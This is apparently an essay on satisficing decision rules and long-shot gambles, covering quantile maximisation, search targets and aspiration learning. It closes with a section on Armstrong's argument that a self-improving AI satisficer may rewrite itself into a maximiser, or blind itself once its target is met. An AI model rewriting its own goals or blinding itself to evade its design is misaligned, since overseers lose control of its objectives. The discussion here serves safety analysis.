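The best-chance rule leaves ties even at a fixed target. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, suggests giving the agent a sequence of targets, each of which breaks the ties left by the ones before. That doesn't help an agent that chooses its own targets. If its first target is 0, it takes the sure 9 when its second target is 9 and the long shot when its second target is 10, so its choice of second target needs a justification.

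### The result depends on how the score is written

The capped-payoff agent raises its target only because of how its score is written. At a fixed target, minimising the expected shortfall would give the same choices. But the expected shortfall never decreases as the target rises, so an agent that chooses its target to minimise shortfall lowers it until no option can fall short, and all its options tie with an expected shortfall of zero.

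There are other ways to write the score. Each formula below ranks the options in the same order at any fixed positive target, but they lead to different choices once the agent can also pick the target:

| Score | Best score for the sure 9 | Sure 8 | Long shot | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target − expected shortfall | 9 | 8 | 100 | Long shot |
| − expected shortfall | 0 | 0 | 0 | No preference |
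| (Target − expected shortfall) ÷ target | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | Either sure payoff |
| Target − 2 × expected shortfall | 9 | 8 | 0 | Sure 9 |

The first row is the ordinary capped-payoff score. The third row divides that score by the target, which must then be above zero. This amounts to ranking options by their chance of paying anything. An agent that uses the third score refuses long shots, but it would also take a sure penny over a 99% chance of a million.

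In the last row, the agent behaves as one might have hoped. It sets a target of 9, prefers the sure 9 to the sure 8, and refuses any long shot with less than an even chance of winning. If it took the long shot, each unit added to its target would raise the score by 1 but also lower it by 1.998, twice the 0.999 chance of losing, so its best target would be 0 however large the prize. But the capped-payoff rule doesn't require a multiplier of 2. With a multiplier of 1.0005, the long shot scores about 50 and the agent takes it.

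The formulas can disagree because each target gives the agent a different utility function. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change any choice made with that function, but it does change how the function's scores compare with another's. The rule therefore can't settle the target by itself, because a designer could make the agent adopt almost any target by adding a large enough constant to every option's score at that target. This wouldn't change how the agent ranks options at any target.

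An agent that chooses its own target also chooses its attitude to risk, guided only by its score. Manski calls option A riskier than option B if, for some crossing point, A is at least as likely as B to end up below any level under that point and at least as likely to end up above any level over it. He proves that raising its target never makes a best-chance agent less willing to take the riskier option.

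A similar difficulty comes up in arguments about satisficing without gambles. *We Are Optimizers* describes Moe, who has five offers for his house, each 20% higher than the one before, and can take any of them at no extra cost. Suppose he accepts the fourth. If he rejected the third because 20% more money is better, he has the same reason to take the fifth. If some other reason to stop at the fourth, such as friendship with the buyer, fully makes up for the lost money, then the fourth offer is the best after all. Either way, the price alone doesn't explain why the fourth offer is good enough.

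### Fixing the required chance

An agent could set its target as high as possible while still being certain to reach it. On the menu, it would set a target of 9 and choose the sure 9. It would then be ranking its options by their worst possible payoffs, which is the max-min rule. The agent could instead use a less strict standard and require only a fixed chance q, such as 95%, of reaching the target. It would give each option the highest target that the option reaches with at least that probability, then take the option with the highest target.

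This is quantile maximisation. Manski thought it was new, although Shinji Kataoka had used it for planning under uncertainty in 1963. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, later identified conditions on an agent's preferences that hold exactly when the agent follows this rule. She labels each agent by a number τ between 0 and 1 that measures its tolerance of downside risk. Leaving aside ties, τ is one minus the required chance, so an agent that demands 95% has a τ of 0.05.

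Whether the agent refuses depends on the percentage:

| Required chance | Sure 9 | Sure 8 | Long shot | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9 | 8 | 0 | Sure 9 |
| 1% | 9 | 8 | 0 | Sure 9 |
| 0.05% | 9 | 8 | 100,000 | Long shot |

If the required chance is above p, the long shot scores 0 however large its prize, so the agent refuses it in the strict sense. Otherwise the long shot scores its whole prize, so an agent with a required chance of 0.05% will give up a sure 9 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10, which no maximiser of expected payoff would do.

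Manski's description of a quantile makes it clearer why the size of the prize doesn't matter. The agent summarises each option by a single guess at its payoff, choosing the guess with the lowest expected penalty for error. With a required chance of 95%, each unit by which the guess is too high carries 19 times the penalty of each unit by which it is too low. For the long shot, raising the guess from 0 to 1 adds 19 × 0.999 to the expected penalty and removes only 0.001. The same is true of each further unit up to the prize, so the best guess is 0 whether the prize is 100,000 or 100 billion.

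A quantile maximiser needs to know only which outcomes are better than which, not by how much. Both Manski and Rostek consider this an advantage. Rostek gives the examples of careers and letter grades, where any numbers an analyst assigned would be somewhat arbitrary. Using only the order of outcomes also makes the agent's refusal of long shots unusually secure, because it doesn't depend on a ceiling on utility. The ranking stays the same if the prizes are in units of utility instead of money. But like the minimum-chance agent, a quantile maximiser ignores the size of unlikely losses. At 95%, it would give up a sure 9 for a 95% chance of 9.01, even if the other 5% were a chance of ruin.

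Abbas and Matheson reject using an option's own percentiles as targets for managers, because a percentile doesn't reflect what the company's owner values. If each project's target is its own fifth percentile, a manager has about a 95% chance of meeting the target whichever project they choose. A quantile maximiser avoids this problem by comparing the percentiles themselves, but someone still has to choose which percentile to compare.

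The agent can't set the required chance of success by applying the same rule again. If it picks the percentage that gives the highest target, it lowers the required chance towards zero until it judges each option by its best possible payoff. It then takes any long shot whose prize is larger than the sure payoff. If it picks the percentage that gives the highest chance of success, it raises the requirement to 100% and judges options by their worst payoffs. These are the two ends of Rostek's scale. Her theory treats the agent's position between them as part of its taste, which an observer can infer from its choices. *Dynamic Quantile Models* (2018) also keeps this position, τ, fixed when it extends the rule to choices over time.

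### Multiplying the target by the chance

The agent could trade the target t off against the chance of reaching it, rather than fixing either, by maximising t × P(X ≥ t). This rule weights each target by the chance of reaching it.

This score makes sense for someone selling a house at a fixed price. If X is the most a buyer would pay and t is the asking price, the seller gets t when X is at least t, and nothing otherwise. The score, t times the probability that X is at least t, is the seller's expected revenue. Suppose one buyer in a thousand is a collector who would pay 100,000, and the rest would pay at most 9. Asking for 9 brings in 9 for certain, and asking for 100,000 brings in 100 on average.

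The agent can again choose the long shot, for the same reason. The long shot's best target is H, where it scores pH, its expected payoff. A sure payoff s has its best target at s, where it scores s. The agent therefore chooses between a sure payoff and a long shot just as a maximiser of expected payoff would.

For other gambles, the score can be lower than the expected payoff but never higher. If payoffs can't be negative, Markov's inequality says that

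t × P(X ≥ t) ≤ E[X].

The outcomes in which the payoff reaches t contribute at least t × P(X ≥ t) to the average, and the remaining outcomes can't reduce it. The average can be much larger than this product. In the St Petersburg game, the chance of winning at least 2^k dollars is 1/2^(k−1), so the product is $2 for every such target. The agent would therefore rather have a sure $3 than play the game, even though the game's expected payoff is infinite. But it would give up the $3 for a one-in-a-billion chance of $4 billion, which scores 4. The agent rejects the St Petersburg game because it counts only one target at a time, so it will still accept a long shot if a single prize is large enough.

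### Giving each target a value

A more general score replaces the target t with a value v(t), where v(0) is 0 and higher targets are worth more. The agent maximises v(t) × P(X ≥ t), so a sure payoff s scores v(s) and a long shot scores p × v(H).

If v has no upper bound, a large enough prize makes the long shot better, however small p is. So the agent refuses the long shot at every prize size only if v is bounded. As with bounded utility, the bound must also be low enough, in this case below v(s)/p.

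When the agent compares sure payoffs with long shots, choosing its target in this way is the same as maximising expected utility, with v as the utility function. The two rules differ when a single option combines a sure payoff with a long shot. Suppose v(t) = t/(t + 1), and someone adds a free one-in-a-thousand chance of another 100,000 to the sure 9. The best target is still 9 and the score is still 0.9, so the agent places no value on the extra chance. An expected-utility maximiser with the same function would want it.

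Abbas and Matheson use a utility function more directly, starting with the owner's, scaled to run from 0 to 1. For each project, they calculate a target, called the aspiration equivalent, such that the project's chance of exceeding it equals the owner's expected utility from the project. A manager who picks the project most likely to exceed its own target therefore picks the one with the highest expected utility for the owner.

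This solves the owner's problem, because the manager's ambition now serves the owner's interests. It also gives a principled way to change the target when prospects improve. But the target comes from the owner's existing utility function, which already determines the owner's attitude to long shots.

### Choosing how to choose

Each outside standard leaves the agent something else to choose, whether a percentage, a value function or a multiplier for the shortfall. If the agent uses another standard to make that choice, that standard needs a justification too. Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* presents this as a general problem about decisions. People do stop asking how to decide, but it is hard to explain what makes it rational to stop at one point instead of another.

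The social theorist Jon Elster argued that an agent should at some level stop deliberating and settle for something satisfactory. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, replies that an agent that acts without further thought has no guarantee of acting satisfactorily. Satisficing also requires the agent to set a target, decide the order in which to examine options, and know how to adjust the target as evidence comes in. The agent can deliberate about any of these, so satisficing does not end the regress.

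Economists ran into the problem when they tried to account for the effort of thinking. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, describes an agent that can take $100 or accept a second payment that depends on a difficult calculation. For instance, the second payment might be nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent knows the rule but not the answer. It could guess the answer or try to work it out, but there may be several methods, and the agent may not know which is best. It could buy a book of algorithms, but first it would have to decide whether the book was worth buying.

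Lipman expands a menu in stages, each time adding every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options already there. He proves that this process eventually reaches a menu that needs no further additions, though it sometimes has to continue beyond an ordinary infinite sequence of stages. The modeller uses these stages to find a complete description of what the agent could do. The agent doesn't have to think through them, and then takes whatever looks best to it.

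Lipman's answer covers which options belong on the menu. It doesn't settle what a satisficer should count as best, because it assumes the agent can already rank the options as it perceives them. If the complete menu includes every possible target and the agent ranks the options by expected capped payoff, it will still raise its target and take the long shot.

Other economists were less optimistic about the regress. Lipman notes that Mongin and Walliser (1988), in *Infinite Regressions in the Optimizing Theory of Decision*, reached different conclusions by a different approach. *Does optimization imply rationality* (Mongin 2000) argues that the regress gives a significant reason to deny that optimising is always rational. Thorstad reports that Mongin's model has a solution only if the agent's deliberation leads to the same action whatever the facts are, which would usually be irrational because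 it ignores evidence. Thorstad also doubts that Lipman's enormous menus have much to do with the problems that agents of limited ability face.

Thorstad's own proposal is level separation. An agent faces separate problems, such as which action to take, how to decide on an action and how to choose a way of deciding. It should judge the options at each level by their own consequences, so an action or a way of deciding is rational if no alternative at the same level has a higher expected utility. The agent doesn't need one solution that covers every level. It may be able to deliberate at only the first few levels, and at a very high level the best course may be not to deliberate at all.

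The usual alternative is that an action is rational if it results from a rational way of deciding. Thorstad objects that good methods sometimes produce bad results. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. It may be rational to leave quick reasoning unchecked most of the time, since checking takes effort, but that doesn't make the answer of 10 cents rational.

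The two views also differ on a satisficer that meets a long shot unexpectedly. Suppose an agent's options have always been sure payoffs of 9 or less, and it has adopted the capped-payoff rule with a target of 9 because that works well and saves effort. When the long shot at 100,000 appears, it keeps its 9. If every choice made by a rational method is rational, so is this refusal. On Thorstad's view, adopting the target may have been sensible, but if the agent's utility equals its payoff, the refusal is still a mistake that lowers its expected utility by 91. If its utility from a payoff of x is x/(x + 1), keeping the 9 is right.

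Level separation allows the agent to stop, but the agent applies a maximising standard at each level. If utility equals payoff and the agent expects to meet such long shots regularly, it should judge its target by the expected utility of using it. If we ignore the time and effort of deliberating, a target above 9,000 is then better than a target of 9, because it leads the agent to take the gamble.

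## What happens if search costs or past payoffs set the target?

An agent that picks its target by its own score can end up with almost any target, so it needs an outside standard, such as the cost of looking for something better or the payoffs it has received so far. A target based on search costs rises with the largest prize on offer, so it doesn't protect the agent from long shots. A target based on past payoffs usually stays modest until the agent sees a rare win. Results without a named author follow from the definitions and are not published findings.

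### Simon's house seller

In the appendix to his 1955 paper, Simon works out the best target for someone selling a house. Each day the seller sets an acceptance price, then takes the highest offer above it or, if there is none, waits until the next day. The best acceptance price for today is the average price the seller would get by waiting and setting the best prices on later days. If there is a last day, on which the seller will take any offer, the seller can calculate the earlier prices by working backwards from it.

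Suppose one offer arrives each day, worth 100,000 with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise 9. The average offer on the last day is 108.99, so the seller should accept nothing lower the day before. Two days before the end, the lowest acceptable price is 0.001 × 100,000 + 0.999 × 108.99, or 208.88. It keeps rising with the time left:

| Days left after today | Lowest acceptable price | Chance of a large offer in those days |
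|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1,004 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9,529 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63,234 | 63.2% |

Even with one day left, the seller turns down an offer of 9 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000. This is much easier than choosing between a sure 9 and the long shot, because waiting costs nothing in Simon's model and a seller who rejects today's 9 will almost certainly be offered another tomorrow.

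Simon didn't expect people to calculate prices like this, because it takes almost complete information about how likely every later offer is. He thought a real seller would start high, watch the offers and gradually adjust the price without calculating probabilities. A seller who starts at 1,000 and lowers the price by 10% a day would reject 45 offers of 9 before accepting one. The chance of a large offer arriving during those 45 days is 4.4%, so this seller will probably settle for 9.

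### What another look is worth

Looking for a better offer usually costs something. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, finds the target by asking when a searcher would be indifferent between keeping what they have and paying for one more look. If the searcher has t, a look that turns up X improves their position by X − t when X is larger, and by nothing otherwise. Leaving aside delays, one more look is just worth its cost c when

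E[max(X − t, 0)] = c.

The value of t that solves this equation is the reservation value. A searcher who wants the highest expected payoff after costs should keep looking until they find something better than this value.

Suppose each look costs 1 and turns up the same offers as before. For a target t between 9 and 100,000, only the large offer exceeds the target, so the equation becomes 0.001 × (100,000 − t) = 1, and t is 99,000. The searcher therefore rejects every ordinary offer. Finding the large offer takes 1,000 looks on average, at a cost of 1,000, so the average net gain is also 99,000.

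Results vary widely around the average, since 1,000 looks still fail 37% of the time. A searcher limited to 100 looks succeeds about 9.5% of the time. If they can return to an earlier offer, their best target is still 99,000, because Weitzman's reservation values don't depend on what else remains to be searched. The other 90.5% of the time, they spend 100 on searching and end up with an offer worth 9.

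A higher cost lowers the target, at first without changing the decision:

| Cost of each look | Best target | Ordinary offer of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99,000 | Rejects |
| 50 | 50,000 | Rejects |
| 99 | 1,000 | Rejects |
| 100 | 8.991 | Accepts |

At a cost of 100 per look, the searcher takes the first offer, whatever it is. But this isn't refusal in the strict sense, because a larger prize would change the decision. If each look costs c and has a chance p of finding the prize, the searcher rejects an offer of 9 whenever the prize exceeds 9 + c/p. At a cost of 1 and a chance of one in a billion, any prize above 1,000,000,009 is enough, and the search then takes a billion looks on average.

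A searcher can pursue a prize that they would refuse in a single choice. Suppose they count any payoff above 5,000 as 5,000. Offered a sure 9 or the one-in-a-thousand long shot, they take the 9, because the long shot is worth only 5 to them. When they search, however, their best target is 4,000, so they turn down a 9. Another look costs them only 1, whereas taking the long shot in the single choice would mean giving up the 9. They would accept the first 9 they find only if they capped payoffs below 1,009.

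The target can also affect choices outside the search. An agent that uses a target of 99,000 on the original menu gives up the sure 9 for the long shot under both the capped-payoff rule and the best-chance rule. Neither option meets a 95% minimum-chance rule.

### Why a searcher may examine long shots first

In Weitzman's main problem, a searcher faces several closed boxes, each with its own cost, delay and range of possible prizes. The prizes are independent across boxes. The searcher opens the boxes one at a time and keeps only the best prize found. Weitzman proves that the searcher should always open the closed box with the highest reservation value next, and stop once the best prize found exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed.

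He illustrates the rule with two ways of developing a cheaper production process. Money loses value at 10% a period, and the company will use only one process in the end. The reservation values below follow from his equation once it allows for the delays:

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 with probability 20%, otherwise 0 |
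| Value if the company tries only this one | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Reservation value | 55.8 | 58.0 |

Alpha is cheaper, faster and safer, and has a higher average payoff. But the company should try omega first, because that raises the programme's expected value from 55.9 to 56.3. If omega succeeds, the company saves the cost of alpha, and if it fails, the company can still develop alpha. The possibility of a bad result therefore doesn't affect when to open a box, but a small chance of a very good result is a reason to open it early.

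If a box costs c to open and immediately pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing, its reservation value is R − c/p. Weitzman points out that, among boxes with the same expected gain after costs, the searcher should first open the one least likely to succeed. If all the prizes are the same size, though, the searcher should start with the box that has the highest ratio of success probability to cost.

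The benefit of starting with a long shot can be tiny. Suppose one box certainly contains 100, another contains 100,000 with probability 1/1,000, and each costs 1 to open. Both have an expected gain of 99, but their reservation values are 99 and 99,000. A searcher who opens the sure box first should still open the other one. Starting with the long shot helps only if it wins, because the searcher can then skip the sure box and save 1, which makes the average saving 0.001.

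Weitzman's result only weakly supports taking long shots. His searcher risks only the cost of opening a box and can always go back to the best prize so far, while an agent that swaps a sure 9 for a long shot cannot get the 9 back. He also leaves out risk aversion and deadlines, and says his rule does not readily extend to other conditions.

### Setting a target without probabilities

A searcher who doesn't know the odds can't calculate a reservation value, but can still use minimax regret, which doesn't require probabilities. An agent's regret is how much worse it does than it could have done with full knowledge, and the rule is to choose the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret. In 2017 Manski used this rule to compare optimising, satisficing and choosing without deliberation.

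A made-up example shows how such a comparison can produce a target. An agent has several options, each with a fixed payoff between 0 and 100,000 that it can't see. If it picks blindly, its regret could be 100,000. If it pays K to find the best option, its regret is K. It can also pay a smaller amount, k, to find an option that pays at least t, or learn that none does. If it finds one, it may still miss an option worth 100,000, so its regret could be 100,000 − t + k. If every option pays less than t, a blind pick leaves its regret below t + k.

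The best target is 50,000, which balances the two worst cases and limits the agent's regret to 50,000 + k. Satisficing is therefore better than optimising if K is more than 50,000 + k, and better than a blind pick if k is less than 50,000.

This target is half the largest possible payoff, however unlikely that payoff is, whereas a reservation value depends on the odds. If a stranger convinced the agent that one option might be worth 100 billion, the target would rise to 50 billion. Even a target of 50,000 would make a capped-payoff agent gamble when choosing from the original menu.

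### Targets that move with experience

Simon suggested that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. This gives a satisficer a way to choose when no option is good enough, or when too many are. An agent can also respond to failure by keeping its aspiration level and looking for more options, which Simon associated with persistence. He saw that one could define an ideal amount of persistence if search costs and payoffs were on one scale, but he thought people generally don't know those costs.

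The economist Reinhard Selten developed this idea into aspiration adaptation theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the agent has several goals that it can't combine into one score, and an aspiration level for each. It raises or lowers these levels depending on what its options allow. One option dominates another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for some goal.

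Suppose an agent treats the size of a prize and the chance of getting it as separate goals. A sure 9 has the better chance and the long shot has the better prize, so neither dominates the other. The agent takes the 9 if it lowers its target for the prize and gambles if it lowers the chance it requires, as with the fallbacks for the minimum-chance rule.

With a single payoff, a simple way to adjust the target is to average it with the latest result. If the target is t and the agent has just received x, then

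new target = λt + (1 − λ)x,

where λ is between 0 and 1. A high λ gives the agent a long memory. With λ = 0.9 and a target of 9, ordinary payoffs of 9 leave the target alone, but a single win of 100,000 raises it to about 10,008. If every later payoff is 9, the target stays more than 1 above 9 for 87 rounds and drops just below 10 on the 88th.

The win can also change what the agent chooses. Suppose that in each round it can have a sure 9 or the long shot, that every gamble after its win loses, and that each loss lowers its target by 10%. A capped-payoff agent takes the long shot only while its target is above 9,000, so it gambles twice and then returns to the 9. A best-chance agent gambles whenever 9 falls short of its target, so it loses 67 gambles before the target drops below 9. The size of the prize now matters even to the best-chance agent, because a larger win raises the target further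 and more losses are needed to lower it.

Before the win, each agent had a target of 9 and refused the long shot, however large the prize. The odds have not changed since. An agent that has had a large win, perhaps by accident, can therefore gamble where an otherwise identical agent refuses.

### When experience leads to the highest expected payoff

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, show that adjusting a target in the right way can eventually turn a satisficer into a maximiser of expected utility. Their agent knows nothing about its options except what has happened when it tried them. In the simplest case, it scores an option by

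number of trials × (average payoff − target),

where payoffs are in units of utility. An untried option scores zero. If an option has done better than the target on average, the agent sticks with what it knows. If everything it has tried has fallen short, it tries something new.

The target has to be realistic and ambitious. It is realistic if the agent keeps moving it towards the highest average payoff of any option so far. It is ambitious if it starts very high or if the agent occasionally raises it a fixed amount above that average. The agent never stops making these raises, but they happen in a shrinking share of rounds.

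Gilboa and Schmeidler consider an agent that chooses repeatedly from a finite set of options. Each option's payoffs are independent from round to round and have a finite average and variance. They prove two results:

- For any given set of options and any probability short of certainty, there is a starting target high enough that, with at least that probability, the agent chooses the best options in almost all rounds in the long run.
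- An agent that keeps raising its target occasionally does the same with probability 1, whatever the options and wherever its target starts.

They remark that it is "more important not to lose hope than to have great expectations".

The long shot meets these conditions for any finite prize. If utility equals payoff, the long shot averages 100, so an agent with a realistic and ambitious target eventually chooses it over the sure 9 almost every time. The agent still looks for something good enough in each round, but it stops refusing the long shot because its target rises.

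Without ambition, the agent may never try the long shot. Suppose its target starts at 5 and it tries the sure 9 first. The 9 is satisfactory, so the agent chooses it again, and its target climbs towards 9 without passing it. The long shot keeps its score of zero, and the agent never tries it. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that a realistic but unambitious agent can stay with an inferior option forever. An ambitious but unrealistic agent has a target so high that all its options are about equally disappointing, so it chooses them about equally often.

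Even an ambitious agent can take a very long time to discover a rare win. In a simplified version, the agent sets its target at the best average so far, except in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it raises the target by 1. While 9 is the best average it has seen, it has a reason to try the long shot only in those rounds, so it tries the long shot about 1,000 times in the first million rounds. After those tries, there is still about a 37% chance that it has never won. The long-run guarantee is true, but it doesn't help an agent that has only a few thousand choices.

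### When the target is the average so far

*Learning to make risk neutral choices in a symmetric world* (DellaVigna and LiCalzi, 2001) reaches a similar result without the unusual scoring rule of *Case-Based Optimization*. Its agent always picks the option most likely to reach its target, then resets the target to the average of its past payoffs. In this model, the agent eventually chooses the option with the highest expected payoff, although its attitude to risk still flips at its target.

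This works because they assume that every option's payoffs spread symmetrically around their average. Suppose one option averages 8 and another averages 10. If the agent keeps choosing the first, its target settles near 8. At that target, the first option succeeds half the time and the second more than half the time, so the agent switches and can't settle on the option with the lower average.

A long shot is about as far from symmetric as a gamble can be. With a target of 9, the agent prefers the sure 9 even though the long shot's average is 100, so it can settle on the 9 for good. Whether it does depends largely on where its target starts, if the starting target counts as the first payoff in the average:

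| Starting target | Losing gambles before 9 is enough | Chance of a win within that many gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 111 | 10.5% |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 67.1% |
| 100,000 | 11,111 | More than 99.99% |

If the agent hasn't won by the time its target falls to 9 or below, it takes the sure 9 from then on. If it wins before then, the win raises its average so much that it almost certainly keeps gambling. Suppose it starts with a target of 1,000 and wins on its 50th gamble. Its average then stays above 9 for more than 11,000 further rounds even if it loses them all, and the chance of losing that many in a row is about 1 in 70,000.

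Another kind of learner doesn't settle completely on either option. In Börgers and Sarin's *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (2000), the agent becomes more likely to repeat a choice after a payoff above its target and less likely to after a payoff below it. The target moves towards the payoffs the agent receives. Börgers and Sarin find that this adjustment can improve the agent's long-run results, because an agent whose target stays too high is dissatisfied even with its best option.

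But the adjustment doesn't usually lead to the highest expected payoff. DellaVigna and LiCalzi attribute this to probability matching, which *Probability matching and reinforcement learning* defines as choosing an action with the probability that it is the best one. The long shot beats the sure 9 in one round out of 1,000, so an agent that matched this probability exactly would take the long shot in 0.1% of rounds and average 9.09, barely more than 9.

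### A target that is out of reach

Some learning models use a fixed target instead. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (Tamatsukuri and Takahashi, 2018) analyses one such rule, risk-sensitive satisficing. It scores each option by multiplying the number of times it has been tried by its average payoff minus the target, exactly as in the simple case-based rule, and the agent always picks the option with the highest score.

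More trials raise an option's score if its average is above the target and lower it if its average is below, so the agent explores when no option is good enough and favors familiar options when some are. In one of their examples, an option tried seven times has averaged 0.4, and another tried twice has averaged 0.6. With a target of 0.7, the scores are −2.1 and −0.2, so the agent chooses the less familiar option. With a target of 0.3, they are 0.7 and 0.6, so it chooses the more familiar one.

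Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if at least one option's true average is above the target, the agent eventually settles on such options. They also argue that if the target lies halfway between the best and second-best averages, the agent's total loss from choosing inferior options stays below a fixed limit, however long it plays. Part of that argument relies on approximations, which they check with simulations.

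Both results are for options that pay either 1 or 0, so neither covers a rare large prize. For the sure 9 and the long shot, which averages 100, the halfway target would be 54.5. With that target, the agent would take the long shot in about 45% of rounds until its first win, so it would probably win within a few thousand rounds. But an agent that could work out this target would already know that the long shot's average was far above 9. With a target of 9, the agent would stay with the sure payoff.

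Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, show that when no option can reach the target, the agent behaves as if it estimated each option's payoff by mixing the average it has observed with the target itself. The larger an option's share of the agent's trials, the more weight the observed average gets. In a simulation with a target of 0.6, the agent alternated between two options for 100 rounds and then abandoned the worse one, which paid off 20% of the time. Its estimate for that option then drifted back towards 0.6, although it hadn't forgotten any results.

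This drift doesn't lead the agent back to a long shot it has abandoned if a sure option pays exactly the target. If the target is 9 and the agent tries the long shot once in 1,000 rounds and loses, its estimate for the long shot is 8.991. The estimate gets closer to 9 with more rounds but never reaches it, so the agent keeps choosing the sure 9.

If the target is too high, the agent never stops exploring. Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight options, each paying 1 with a probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. With a target of 1, the agent's total loss from not choosing the best option grew linearly. Lowering the target in response to the results reduced this loss, and the agent then outperformed one using a rival satisficing method.

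Their adjustment compares the option with the best average so far against each of the others. The target stays well above that average while another option might still turn out to be better, and falls towards it as evidence against the others builds up. Suppose one option has paid off half the time and the only other option has failed in all ten of its trials. With the target fixed at 1, the agent would choose the failing option about a third of the time in the long run. The adjustment lowers the target to 0.5005, and with the target fixed there, the agent would choose the failing option only about 0.1% of the time.

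That is sensible when no payoff can exceed 1. An option that succeeds at least half the time has less than a one in a thousand chance of failing ten times in a row, so ten failures are good evidence that an option isn't the better one. They are much weaker evidence when the prize could be 100,000. An option with that prize is worth more than 9 on average if its chance of winning is above 9 in 100,000, and at about those odds it would fail 100 times in a row about 99% of the time.

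An agent that wanted strong evidence from experience alone would have to give up almost 300,000, three times the prize. At odds of 9 in 100,000, a run of about 33,300 straight failures has a 5% chance, and the agent would give up a sure 9 on each try. If it doesn't know how large the prize might be, no number of failures can show that the long shot averages less than 9. An agent that lowers its target after a few dozen failures will usually pass up the long shot without having learned whether it was worth taking.

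## Would an agent that can rewrite its own rule keep its target?

A modest target stops an agent from gambling only while the agent keeps that target, and a program that can edit its own code might not keep it. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argues that a self-improving AI designed to be content with a certain level of expected utility could easily reach that level by turning itself into a maximiser. The capped-payoff and best-chance rules give an agent no such reason to switch. The content-on-average and minimum-chance rules sometimes do, and the agent may then take long shots it would otherwise have declined. As before, results without a named source follow from the definitions.

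### An easy way to reach the target

Armstrong compares two agents that differ only in their rule. The maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, and the satisficer sometimes doesn't, so expected utility is at least as high with the maximiser in charge. A satisficer with a complicated strategy for reaching its target could instead rewrite itself as a maximiser and leave the strategy to its new self, which is less work if the rewrite is simple. Armstrong concludes that unless designers can ban every variant of this move, they should assume that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers. He allows one exception, where other agents punish the agent for being a maximiser.

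This shows that the satisficer may switch, but not that it prefers to. One commenter asked why an agent that already expects to reach its target wouldn't stay as it is. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser meets the target, whereas remaining a satisficer might not. His reply covers an agent that would otherwise fall short, but an agent that can reach its target either way has no preference between the two.

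Armstrong explained the asymmetry in a later post, *Agents that don't become maximisers*. A satisficer needs expected utility only to reach a certain level, and if any policy reaches it, the best policy does too. A maximiser can't accept a good-enough policy when a better one is available. An agent can therefore switch from satisficing to maximising without breaking its rule, but it can't switch back.

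### Sally's game show

Another commenter described a case in which a satisficer strictly prefers to switch. Sally has a target of 9 paperclips and appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she gets 10 if she turns those down.

After winning the toss, Sally would accept the 9, because it meets her target. Before the toss, this makes her expected payoff 8.5, which is below her target. A maximiser would wait for the 10, which raises the expected payoff to 9. Sally can therefore meet her target by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

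Here are the scores for both plans, and for a third in which the second prize is a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 instead of the 10:

| If Sally wins the toss, she | Content-on-average, target 9 | Capped-payoff, target 9 | Chance of at least 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the 9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Waits for the 10 | 9 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Waits for the long shot | 9 | 4.0045 | 0.05% |

If the second prize is the long shot, Sally's expected payoff reaches 9 only if she plans to gamble. Her rule would have let her keep the 9 after winning the toss. But if she can rewrite herself before the toss, she'll make sure that she gives up the 9.

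A third commenter objected that the example mixes up two kinds of satisficer, since an agent with a bounded utility function wouldn't distinguish between 9 and 10. That is true of the capped-payoff rule, under which the first two plans tie. But Armstrong's argument was about an agent that is content with a level of expected utility, and the example works for that agent.

Sally only has to commit herself to one choice, not become a maximiser in general. The commenters noticed that an agent that picks a whole strategy in advance would make that commitment anyway. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent already behaves like a maximiser in many situations. These are the situations where only the best strategy reaches the target. With a target of 8.5, Sally could plan to take the 9 and stop there.

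Under the minimum-chance rule, an agent's best plan in advance can also differ from the choice it must make later, as happened to the anti-Pascaline agent with its coupons. Suppose a draw gives an agent a sure 9 with probability 96%, and otherwise a choice between a sure 9 and the long shot at 100,000. The agent requires a 95% chance of reaching 9, and it picks the plan with the highest expected payoff among those that pass. Before the draw, a plan to take the long shot if offered passes, because the agent already has a 96% chance of getting 9, and the plan raises the expected payoff from 9 to 12.64. If the agent is then offered the choice, the long shot on its own fails the 95% test, so the agent has to take the 9. An agent that could rewrite its rule before the draw would remove that requirement so that it could take the long shot.

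Armstrong also tried requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the target at all later times. He found that the agent could satisfy this by blinding itself or turning itself off as soon as it reached the target, because its expected utility can't fall if it learns nothing new. It could take a long shot and never check the result.

### When the target is part of the utility function

The capped-payoff and best-chance rules avoid Sally's problem because they maximise the expected value of a fixed utility function. A plan's score is the average of its scores after each thing the agent might learn, so an agent that picks the best option in every case also follows the best plan. By the agent's own standard, then, a successor with the same target and the same information does at least as well as any other. If a capped-payoff agent with a target of 9 expects to choose tomorrow between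 a sure 9 and the long shot, keeping the target scores 9, while becoming a maximiser of plain payoff scores 0.009 because it would take the long shot.

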